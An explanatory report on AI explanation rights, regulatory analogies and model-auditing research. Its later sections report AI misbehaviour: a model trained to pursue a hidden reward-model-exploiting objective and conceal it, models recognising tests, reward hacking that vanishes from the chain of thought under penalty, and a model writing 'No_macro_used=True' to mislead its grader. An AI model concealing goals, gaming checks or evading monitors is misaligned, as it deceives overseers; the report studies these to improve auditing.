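- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this, and the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

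The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the official versions of the GDPR. The Dutch text has a word for "useful", the Romanian "relevant" and the Spanish "significant". The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It found that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. Article 15 therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case. The Court supported this reading by citing Recital 71, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had considered too weak to create a right.

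The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. If D&B had sent CK an exact formula with forty weights, she might still not have known whether she was refused the contract because of her age or her address. The Court added that a controller can't avoid the duty because its system is complex. The American CFPB took the same position in its non-binding circulars, whereas national courts in the EU have to follow the CJEU's interpretation.

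The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept, as a sufficient answer, information on how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the Court didn't use the term and left the decision to the Vienna court.

Such an answer would be easier for CK to understand than the expert's list, but harder for her to verify. The Vienna court had worried that companies could give false information if nobody could check it. Under the CJEU's ruling, CK can check that her own data are correct, and D&B must explain why the score it sent her differed from the assessment behind the refusal. But the CJEU did not say that she must receive enough to test the whole explanation herself.

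### Who weighs a claimed trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

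A controller that objects to disclosure, or whose explanation would reveal other people's data, must instead give the material to the competent data protection authority or court. The authority or court then weighs the person's interest in understanding and contesting the decision against the controller's interest in secrecy or other people's privacy, and can order full or partial disclosure. It must judge each case on its facts, and under Recital 63 the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

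This partly addresses the fear of copying, because showing a formula to an official does not make it public, and the staff of data protection authorities have a duty of professional secrecy even after they leave. The arrangement resembles the confidential access that Brundage and colleagues want for AI auditors. It works only if the official can understand the material. The Vienna court needed an expert's help with a credit score, and the weights of a language model would be far harder to interpret.

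### Article 86 of the AI Act

In 2024, the EU added a second right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system, such as a bank, must give a person who asks "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental rights.

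Article 86 covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. The right can apply even when a human makes the final decision, as long as the decision is based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so many cases fall under the GDPR instead. An assessment published by AlgoSoc, a research program on algorithms in society, predicted that this would limit the right's practical effect.

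It is also unclear how much a deployer has to explain. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* takes the narrow view that the deployer must describe the AI's role and the content of the decision but not the logic behind it. The European consumer organization BEUC disagrees in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard should apply to Article 86, which also refers to meaningful explanations, and that people should learn enough to recognize a breach of the act and complain about it. The narrow view follows the wording more closely, but BEUC's would better serve someone deciding whether to complain, for whom a statement such as "the AI produced a score and our employee considered it" would be nearly useless.

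When people can use the right depends on *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main rules for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. Legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *AI Omnibus deal* that the delay leaves people affected by AI without the promised protection for longer.

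The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendment left the act's general starting date unchanged, so Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026.

But it probably gives people little before December 2027. The rule that makes Annex III systems "high-risk" is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply yet, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The bank could also cite the amended Article 111. Under that article, the act covers operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market or in use before the Chapter III date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Read literally, this exempts every Annex III system now in use, and an unchanged credit model could stay exempt after 2027. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030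 in any case.

An applicant could reply that legislators who wanted to postpone Article 86 would have done so expressly. She could also point to the amendment's recitals, which discuss the exemption mainly as relief for companies that sell such systems. The official texts don't resolve the conflict. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 for the Annex III rules and does not mention Article 86. Until a court or the Commission clarifies the matter, an applicant is better off relying on the GDPR wherever it applies.

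### What applicants have received

SCHUFA gave OQ a score and a general outline. D&B gave CK a misleading score and a remark about equal weighting. More than five years after she won in the Austrian court, CK was still waiting for judges to decide what the company had to tell her. These two cases show that a determined company could withhold an explanation for years, but not how often people get a useful answer, since anyone who did had no reason to sue.

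Both companies relied on secrecy, although explaining their scoring was technically possible. SCHUFA knew its factors and weights but called them secret, and the expert in Vienna could list exactly what D&B should provide. Unclear law helped them. Until 2023 a credit agency could argue that it made no decisions, and until 2025 a controller could argue that it owed only a general description of its system. Weak enforcement also hurt CK, because the City of Vienna accepted an answer that a court had already found inadequate. BEUC fears that Article 86 could likewise become a "purely formal obligation" without official guidelines.

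Both disputes were about credit scores, however, and a lender that uses a language model would have more trouble complying. It could still find counterfactuals by altering the application and running the model again. But the CJEU requires an account of the principles the system actually applied. The lender couldn't take that from the model's chain of thought, which can leave out what changed the decision, as Arcuschin and colleagues found. If the counterfactuals did not satisfy a court, the lender might have to use a model it can explain, as many American lenders did.

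## Two demands made before the technology existed: conflict minerals and car exhausts

Two American laws from outside AI show what can happen when companies do not yet have the means to comply. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet, by contrast, could have explained their credit scores but kept the details secret. A 2010 law made companies report whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups, and more than a decade later most still couldn't tell. A 1970 law required car makers to cut exhaust emissions by about 90 per cent, and they did, but years later than Congress had wanted.

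### A duty to find out

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) raise money from mines that produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, for example by charging miners for access. All four metals are used in electronics. In section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to make companies disclose their use of these "conflict minerals". The SEC's final rule, *Conflict Minerals* (2012), explains that publicity and more careful buying were expected to reduce the armed groups' income and press them to stop fighting.

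The rule applies to companies that file reports with the SEC and need one of the four minerals to make their products. A phone maker, for instance, starts with a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", which usually means asking its suppliers. If it has reason to believe that its minerals may have come from the DRC or one of nine neighboring countries, and may not be scrap, it must investigate their source and publish a report, but it may keep buying them. Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* points out that a company that discovers it has supported armed groups only has to disclose this and faces no penalty.

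The SEC's fact sheet, *Disclosing the Use of Conflict Minerals* (2012), describes when companies had to hire an independent auditor. A company needed an audit whether it found its products "DRC conflict free" or found that it could not call them that. But for the first two years, or four for smaller companies, a company could label its products "DRC conflict undeterminable" and skip the audit. During that time, a company that found out where its minerals came from had to pay for an audit it could have skipped had it not known.

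### Why the trail ends at the smelter

Tantalum may pass from a mine through traders, an exporter, a smelter and several layers of component makers before it reaches a phone. A smelter melts together ore from many places, so nobody can tell from a finished component which mine supplied the tantalum. Even a company that knew the mine would still have to find out whether an armed group took a share of the proceeds.

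The phone maker therefore depends on other people's records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains the usual methods in *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The phone maker asks its suppliers in a questionnaire which smelters they use, then looks up those smelters on lists kept by audit programs. The smelters in turn may rely on tagging schemes. At a mine that inspectors have found free of armed groups, workers bag the ore with a tag that stays with it until export.

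All of these methods have gaps. In 2023 an estimated 43 per cent of companies reported incomplete or inaccurate answers from suppliers. Some suppliers list the smelters for everything they sell, including products the phone maker never bought. In a 2022 investigation, the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had allowed minerals from uninspected mines, some occupied by armed groups, to pass as approved. Gold is the hardest to trace because it is valuable in small amounts and easy to smuggle.

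Smelters know which countries they buy from but regard this as commercially sensitive. Some audit programs therefore give customers only a combined list of countries for all their smelters, so a phone maker can't tell which countries its own metal came from. Better tracing technology would not fix this part of the problem, because the smelters already have the information.

### Ten years of filings

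GAO estimated the results of the companies' first inquiries from samples of their filings, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points:

| Year | Companies that filed | Reached a preliminary view of origin | Could not determine origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 30% | 67% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 42% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 49% | 41% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 53% | 34% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 56% | 27% |
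| 2019 | 1,083 | 50% | 36% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 29% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 66% | 31% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 51% | 41% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 63% | 33% |

The remaining companies gave no clear answer. The table shows some progress since 2015, but the increase comes from companies that gave a "preliminary view", which can be no more than a belief that the minerals may have come from the region.

Companies that investigated further made no lasting progress in confirming the source of their minerals. In 2015, 67 per cent of them could not do so, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and Lumb (2017) gives 55 per cent for 2016. The share fell to 44 per cent in 2020, according to GAO, then rose to 53 per cent in 2022 and 62 per cent in 2023. None of the companies in the 2023 sample that investigated further could rule out the region.

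There was more improvement on the question Congress cared about most. Of the companies that investigated, 97 per cent in 2015 and 99 per cent in 2016 could not say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. By 2023, 15 per cent said they could, and all of them said the minerals had not. It is hard to know how much to trust those answers, because only seven of the 1,017 companies filed an independent audit, and such an audit covers how a company investigated, not whether its conclusion is true.

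Tracing has improved a little. In 2021 the refiner Metalor and the University of Lausanne introduced a "geoforensic passport", which compares the composition of mined gold with samples from the mine it supposedly came from. This could expose a false label, but it can't detect a payment to a militia. It also probably works only before refining, which removes most of the impurities that identify the gold's origin.

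### The court ruling and the cost

In April 2014, weeks before the first filings were due, a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule against a challenge from the National Association of Manufacturers. But it found that the government violated the First Amendment by making companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The SEC's staff then told companies that they didn't have to use any of the labels and needed an audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. The grace period for "undeterminable" products later ended with little effect, because companies could keep reporting that they didn't know and avoid an audit.

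In 2017 the staff added that it would not recommend action against companies that left out the further investigation. The commission can still enforce the requirement, but people in the industry told GAO that some companies expect no penalties. Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* reports no notable regulatory change since 2017.

Before the rule took effect, much of the argument was about its cost. Treasury & Risk's *Conflict Minerals Rule Could Be Costly* (2012) reported that the SEC first estimated $71.2 million, that an official later put the cost at $3 billion to $4 billion, and that the manufacturers' association expected $9 billion to $16 billion. Researchers at Tulane University thought the first figure too low and the last too high. A letter from two leaders of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), who want the rule ended or waived, cites 2015 press coverage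 saying that companies had spent about $709 million and six million staff hours. That is less than a quarter of the SEC's $3 billion. The cost may have been lower partly because companies had to pay for asking questions but did not have to get answers.

The rule had some influence on buyers. People in the industry told GAO that it had encouraged companies to track their minerals, and one company dropped every smelter that failed an audit program's standard. But GAO found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern DRC. It linked the rule to a spread of violence around small gold mines, possibly because armed groups fought harder for gold, the mineral easiest to move and hardest to trace. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods. A bill to repeal section 1502, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7085* (2026), cleared committee in March 2026.

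### Ninety per cent in five years

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 set much more demanding targets. New cars had to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year than 1970 cars did. For nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, the law required a 90 per cent cut from 1971 levels by 1976. Senator Edmund Muskie and his allies based these figures on what public health required, without first establishing that engineers could achieve them.

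No manufacturer was producing a car that came close to meeting the bill's limits. Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could stop car production in 1975. Congress had reasons to doubt such warnings. In 1964 car makers had told California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but they installed them on the 1966 models after the state approved devices from outside companies. In 1969 the Justice Department had settled a lawsuit that accused the car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

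The law gave manufacturers a strong reason to try. They couldn't sell a model until the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had certified it, and each car sold without a certificate could cost them $10,000. The EPA could postpone each deadline by one year, but only if a manufacturer had made a good-faith effort and the technology was still unavailable.

The best candidate was the catalytic converter, which chemists had been working on since the 1950s. Exhaust flows through a structure coated with metals such as platinum, where carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead in gasoline ruined the coating, so the converter was of little use until drivers could buy unleaded fuel. Car makers could not have solved that problem alone, and the EPA required larger filling stations to sell unleaded fuel from July 1974.

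Carmakers asked for more time to meet the 1975 limits, but William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused in 1972. In February 1973, a federal appeals court told him to reconsider in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* because the EPA had not adequately supported its prediction that the technology would be ready. The court also thought that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one. By then Honda had shown that a small car with a redesigned engine could meet the limits without a catalytic converter, but that did not prove that Detroit could do the same with millions of large cars.

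Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April 1973 and set interim limits for 1975, with stricter ones in California. Most new cars sold in the United States in 1975 had converters. Congress and the EPA postponed the final limits several more times, partly because of the oil crisis and fears that converters would emit sulfuric acid. In 1977 Congress set new dates and loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides.

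| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | Original model year | Year the limit took effect nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models through 1982 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | Phased in from 1994 |

Nitrogen oxides took the longest to control because the chemistry is harder. A converter has to remove oxygen from them while adding it to the other two pollutants, which works only if the engine keeps its mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range. Volvo sold cars in California with an oxygen sensor and a "three-way" converter from the 1977 model year, and the combination became common in the early 1980s.

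### When a demand creates the means

The exhaust limits show that a legal demand can succeed even if the technology to meet it doesn't exist yet. But they are an imperfect comparison for transparency rules, because Congress demanded cleaner exhaust, not information about it. That probably explains much of the difference in results. An EPA technician could put a car on rollers and measure what came out of the tailpipe, whatever the manufacturer claimed. The SEC has no such test for the minerals in a phone, and according to the House leaders' letter, even the Commerce Department could not determine which smelters' minerals had financed armed groups.

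Manufacturers still cheated on the exhaust test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognized when they were being tested and reduced emissions only then. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars on the road and found far higher emissions, which helped the EPA uncover the fraud in 2015. An outsider who suspects that a conflict minerals report is false would have to go to the mine to check it.

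The threatened penalty for car makers was severe but not entirely credible, since no government wanted to close General Motors. That helps explain why the deadlines moved so often. The threat was more believable against a single company that fell behind its competitors, because buyers could buy from the others. Interim limits, which car makers still had to meet, reduced the harm from the postponements. The conflict minerals rule also had a grace period, but after the court ruling, companies did not have to know any more when it ended than when it began.

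A car maker that couldn't meet the exhaust limit had to ask for an extension and show that it had tried, but a phone maker that can't determine where its tantalum came from can comply by saying so in its report. The phone maker also has limited power to find out, because it doesn't run the smelter, while a car maker designs its own engines.

Some technical problems take longer to solve even under a well-designed demand. The limits for nitrogen oxides had the same kind of test and the same penalties as the other exhaust limits, but took effect 18 years late. A demand seems most likely to produce the missing technology when engineers already have a promising approach, outsiders can measure the result, and the company responsible can change that result and loses more by failing than by trying. Extra time helps if it comes with interim targets. If a rule accepts "we could not determine" as an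 answer, companies can comply by documenting their search instead of developing the technology. Two cases can't establish how much each condition matters, particularly since the conflict minerals rule failed to meet most of them at once.

American credit law meets some of these conditions because it doesn't exempt lenders that can't give accurate reasons, but no outsider routinely checks those reasons. A law requiring vendors to explain how a language model works internally would face the same difficulty, because interpretability has no accepted measure comparable to grams per mile. Legislators could more easily limit something testers can measure, such as how often changing an applicant's religion alters a loan decision, and let vendors work out how to meet the limit.

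## What auditors find with and without access to a model's insides

Without looking inside a model, a tester can measure how often an applicant's religion changes its loan decisions. It is harder to determine from outside whether the vendor passed on the model's real answers, or whether the model pursues a goal its developer never intended. For years, people argued mostly from principle about how much access auditors need to answer such questions.

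While lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated.

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued against audits that rely on outputs alone. A model accepts so many possible inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The auditor also can't tell whether a harmless answer comes from the model itself or from a filter around it. A vendor that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Casper and colleagues also consider many black-box methods for producing counterfactual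 explanations misleading, which is a problem for any European lender that hopes to satisfy a court with them.

Google's remark was about source code, though, and a language model's code reveals little about how the model treats loan applicants. The code sets out the order of the calculations, but the model's behavior depends on its weights. Even if Google is right that testing works better than reading the code, it doesn't follow that testing works better than examining the activations.

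### Measuring what access is worth

In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured what auditors find with and without access to a model's internals. They also asked whether more queries or more computing power could make up for a lack of access.

The researchers simulated audits by training probes, in this case small neural networks, on whatever the auditor could see, including plain outputs. They varied the auditor's access, data and compute. Access started with the model's final answer, then extended to its score or word probabilities, and then to its hidden layers (the layers of calculation between input and output), added one at a time starting with the one closest to the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts, and compute meant the size of the probe.

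On a chart of the results, each contour line connects combinations of resources that give an equally good audit. If the line slopes, the auditor can trade one resource for another, but if it runs parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit. Each point on these charts shows the best of 64 runs, so an auditor who trained a single probe would probably do a little worse, but a cleverer method might do better with the same resources.

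One of the simulated audits measured a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If the average predicted chance of approval is 0.62 for one group and 0.55 for the other, the gap is 0.07. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, pushing some toward large gaps and others toward small ones. The probe had to estimate the gap of a classifier it had not seen in training, using 4 to 100 queries split evenly between the two groups.

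They scored the estimates by mean absolute error, the average distance between estimate and truth. If two models have true gaps of 0.10 and 0.20 and an auditor estimates 0.13 and 0.19, the errors are 0.03 and 0.01, and the mean absolute error is 0.02.

More access to the classifiers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifiers' final answers alone gave a fairly accurate estimate.

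Goyal and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a fairness gap is defined by a model's outputs. Compute may have mattered partly because of how they designed the study. An auditor who could send the model a few thousand applications could estimate the gap without a neural network, by subtracting one group's average from the other's. For this kind of audit, Google's preference for testing inputs and outputs looks right.

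### When the vendor substitutes an answer

Testing a model's outputs works only if the outputs are genuine. Suppose an auditor submits a loan application from a member of a minority, and the lender secretly runs a similar application from someone else and reports that result. Goyal and colleagues simulated this kind of cheating with 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they found the most similar input that led to the opposite decision with about the same confidence, and returned the response to that input instead.

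Here they measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen substituted response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect detector gives 1. The comparison of credit models used the same measure, written as a percentage, for how often a model ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter.

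With only the final decisions, the probe stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had and however large it was. A refusal looks the same whichever application it belongs to. Access made the difference, here averaged over all amounts of data and compute:

| What the auditor sees in addition | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| The score behind the decision | 0.08 |
| The hidden layer closest to the output | 0.06 |
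| The middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| The hidden layer closest to the input | 0.05 |

The layer closest to the input probably helps because it carries details of the application that later layers have lost. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did.

The gains bring the average to roughly 0.69, so even an auditor with access to every layer would often be wrong about a single response. The experiment also made cheating easier to detect in one respect, because the activations really came from the substituted input. A vendor could try to fake the activations too, although Goyal and colleagues think faking many consistent layers is harder than flipping an answer.

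An outsider might still catch a cheating vendor from outputs, despite the result at 0.50. The probe judged each response separately, whereas an auditor could repeat her queries through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers. She couldn't do that with a model the vendor has not yet released.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

Goyal and colleagues ran their remaining audit on four language models with downloadable weights, the largest with 72 billion parameters. In each conversation, the user asks whether a statement is true, and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the prompt calls for deception and the model gives a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

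The average AUROC depended on both access and data:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer therefore helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. Nearly all of that gain came from the layer closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

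A vendor that refuses to open the whole model might agree to show one late layer, and for this task the auditor would lose little. But the results varied by model. Probes using the reply text alone reached 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. Probes on Mistral also kept improving with deeper layers, and for that model more data could make up for missing layers. A regulator who based an access requirement on tests of one model could easily get it wrong for another.

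The more serious limit was that the same probes did much worse on three other kinds of lie. In the first, a user states a harmful purpose and the model denies knowing something it knows. In the second, the model gives a different answer under such pressure than it gives in neutral conditions. In the third, it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on these three. On answers changed under pressure, with 3,000 transcripts, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

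More training data generally made this worse for probes with access to hidden layers, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. More access also made it worse for some kinds of lie. A plausible explanation is that the probes partly detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. On Llama, the drop was smallest for false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also contain an instruction to lie.

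Auditors mostly care about lies that nobody requested, and they will have few confirmed examples to train a probe on. The 0.98 figure measures how well a detector works when they already know what they are looking for, so it is weak evidence that access to activations would let them certify a model as honest. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which white-box probes for deception only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

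### A search for a hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested a more open-ended kind of search in an exercise they called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams with different access to find it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data found the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

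The objective concerned the model's own training. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Anthropic researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

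Anyone who asks such a model for a few recipes may notice that it adds chocolate to them. To win the game, an auditor has to explain the model's odd habits by discovering that they all exploit known errors in reward models.

The winning team had both white-box access and the training data, while the losing team had neither. The result is often cited in favor of white-box access, but the training data may have mattered more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at the task relied crucially on that data. They cite a study in which AI agents acted as auditors using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation down into a combination of learned features. The agents succeeded when the tool's own training included the invented documents and failed when it didn't, so the tool may have helped mainly by finding incriminating documents.

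That would help little with a model whose bad behavior came from very rare documents, or from no particular document. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that could find the objective in the activations without the training data.

### Turning activations into text and back

They call the tool a natural language autoencoder. It uses the model under study, the target, and two further copies of it, and works like this:

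1. The researchers run the target on some text and record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy called the verbalizer receives a request to describe an activation, with the recorded activation in place of one of the tokens. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. A shortened copy called the reconstructor reads only that description and produces an activation.
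4. Training software compares the reconstructed activation with the original and adjusts both copies to bring them closer together next time.

The error is the squared distance between the original activation *h* and its reconstruction *ĥ*, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², averaged over many activations. The researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's is 0.15, the description captures 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 70 per cent, of the variation. The finished tools captured between 60 and 80 per cent.

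The reconstructor receives only the text, so whatever it gets right about a particular activation must have come from that text. But the scoring doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early experiments, the verbalizer produced garbled text even as the score improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' plain meaning.

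The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and at the line break the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in that text, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time the model then changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".

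### How often the tool finds the objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model from the auditing game. The agent could talk to the model and use various tools. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents with the new tool but no training data found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without the new tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

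In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations, which mentioned known biases of reward models. This is clear progress, because the objective could be read from the activations. But at least 85 per cent of attempts with the tool still failed to find it, and everyone who set the task knew there was something to find.

The researchers also relied on earlier work to decide where to apply the tool. They chose a layer just before the model's midpoint because a relevant feature had already been found there. The output of a version trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model behind them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

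Access to the right training data remained very effective. When agents could search only the documents from the model's initial training, they often looked up "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help them further. When they could also search data from later stages of training, they mostly looked there and did worse. In that case, the tool did help.

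Anthropic has also used the tool to investigate faults in real models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations showed that it was representing the user as a native speaker of that language long before it switched. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

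### Invented details

The tool's descriptions can be false. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a conversation that didn't contain it. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a particular source that wasn't mentioned in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such errors at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate.

The verbalizer's descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can catch a mistake about the text by rereading it, but she can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way, and those are the claims she wants the tool for. The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it may also infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic therefore reads the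 descriptions for themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

The same difficulty affects one of the tool's most interesting uses, detecting whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a safety test may behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The tool's descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognized an evaluation on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. The figure was below 1 per cent for real conversations with users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

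Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognized a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly. They rewrote the test questions to look more like ordinary requests, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same. But in a test of whether a model would resort to blackmail, the tool detected less awareness than the model had expressed in its written responses, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model has recognized one.

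The computation required is another obstacle. The tool writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing a 1,000-token loan application at a single layer would take about half a million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training a version for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the preparatory stage. They have released their code and finished tools for several models with downloadable weights. For a closed model, the vendor would have to train the tool or let an outsider train it on the vendor's machines.

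### Shortcuts missing from the chain of thought

Reading a model's chain of thought takes much less work than decoding its activations. In the loan experiment, the chain of thought usually left out religion's influence, and training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) gives an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task, such as by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

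According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty seems to have taught the model to write less about the shortcuts it was still taking.

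Even at the end, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks. An auditor who finds a shortcut mentioned in the chain of thought therefore has useful evidence, but she can conclude much less if she finds no mention of one. To judge how much less, she would need to know whether the vendor had ever penalized or rewarded the reasoning text in training, and only the vendor has those records.

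Newer models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

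A model's activations can sometimes provide information missing from what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training task for Claude Mythos Preview that prohibited macros, a kind of shorthand in code. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. It didn't explain why in anything it wrote, but the text decoded from its activations described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

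### Interpretability in late 2026

The companies' own research teams have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved from reverse-engineering models toward practical problems (Smith and co-authors, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how these work together. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehavior that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal.

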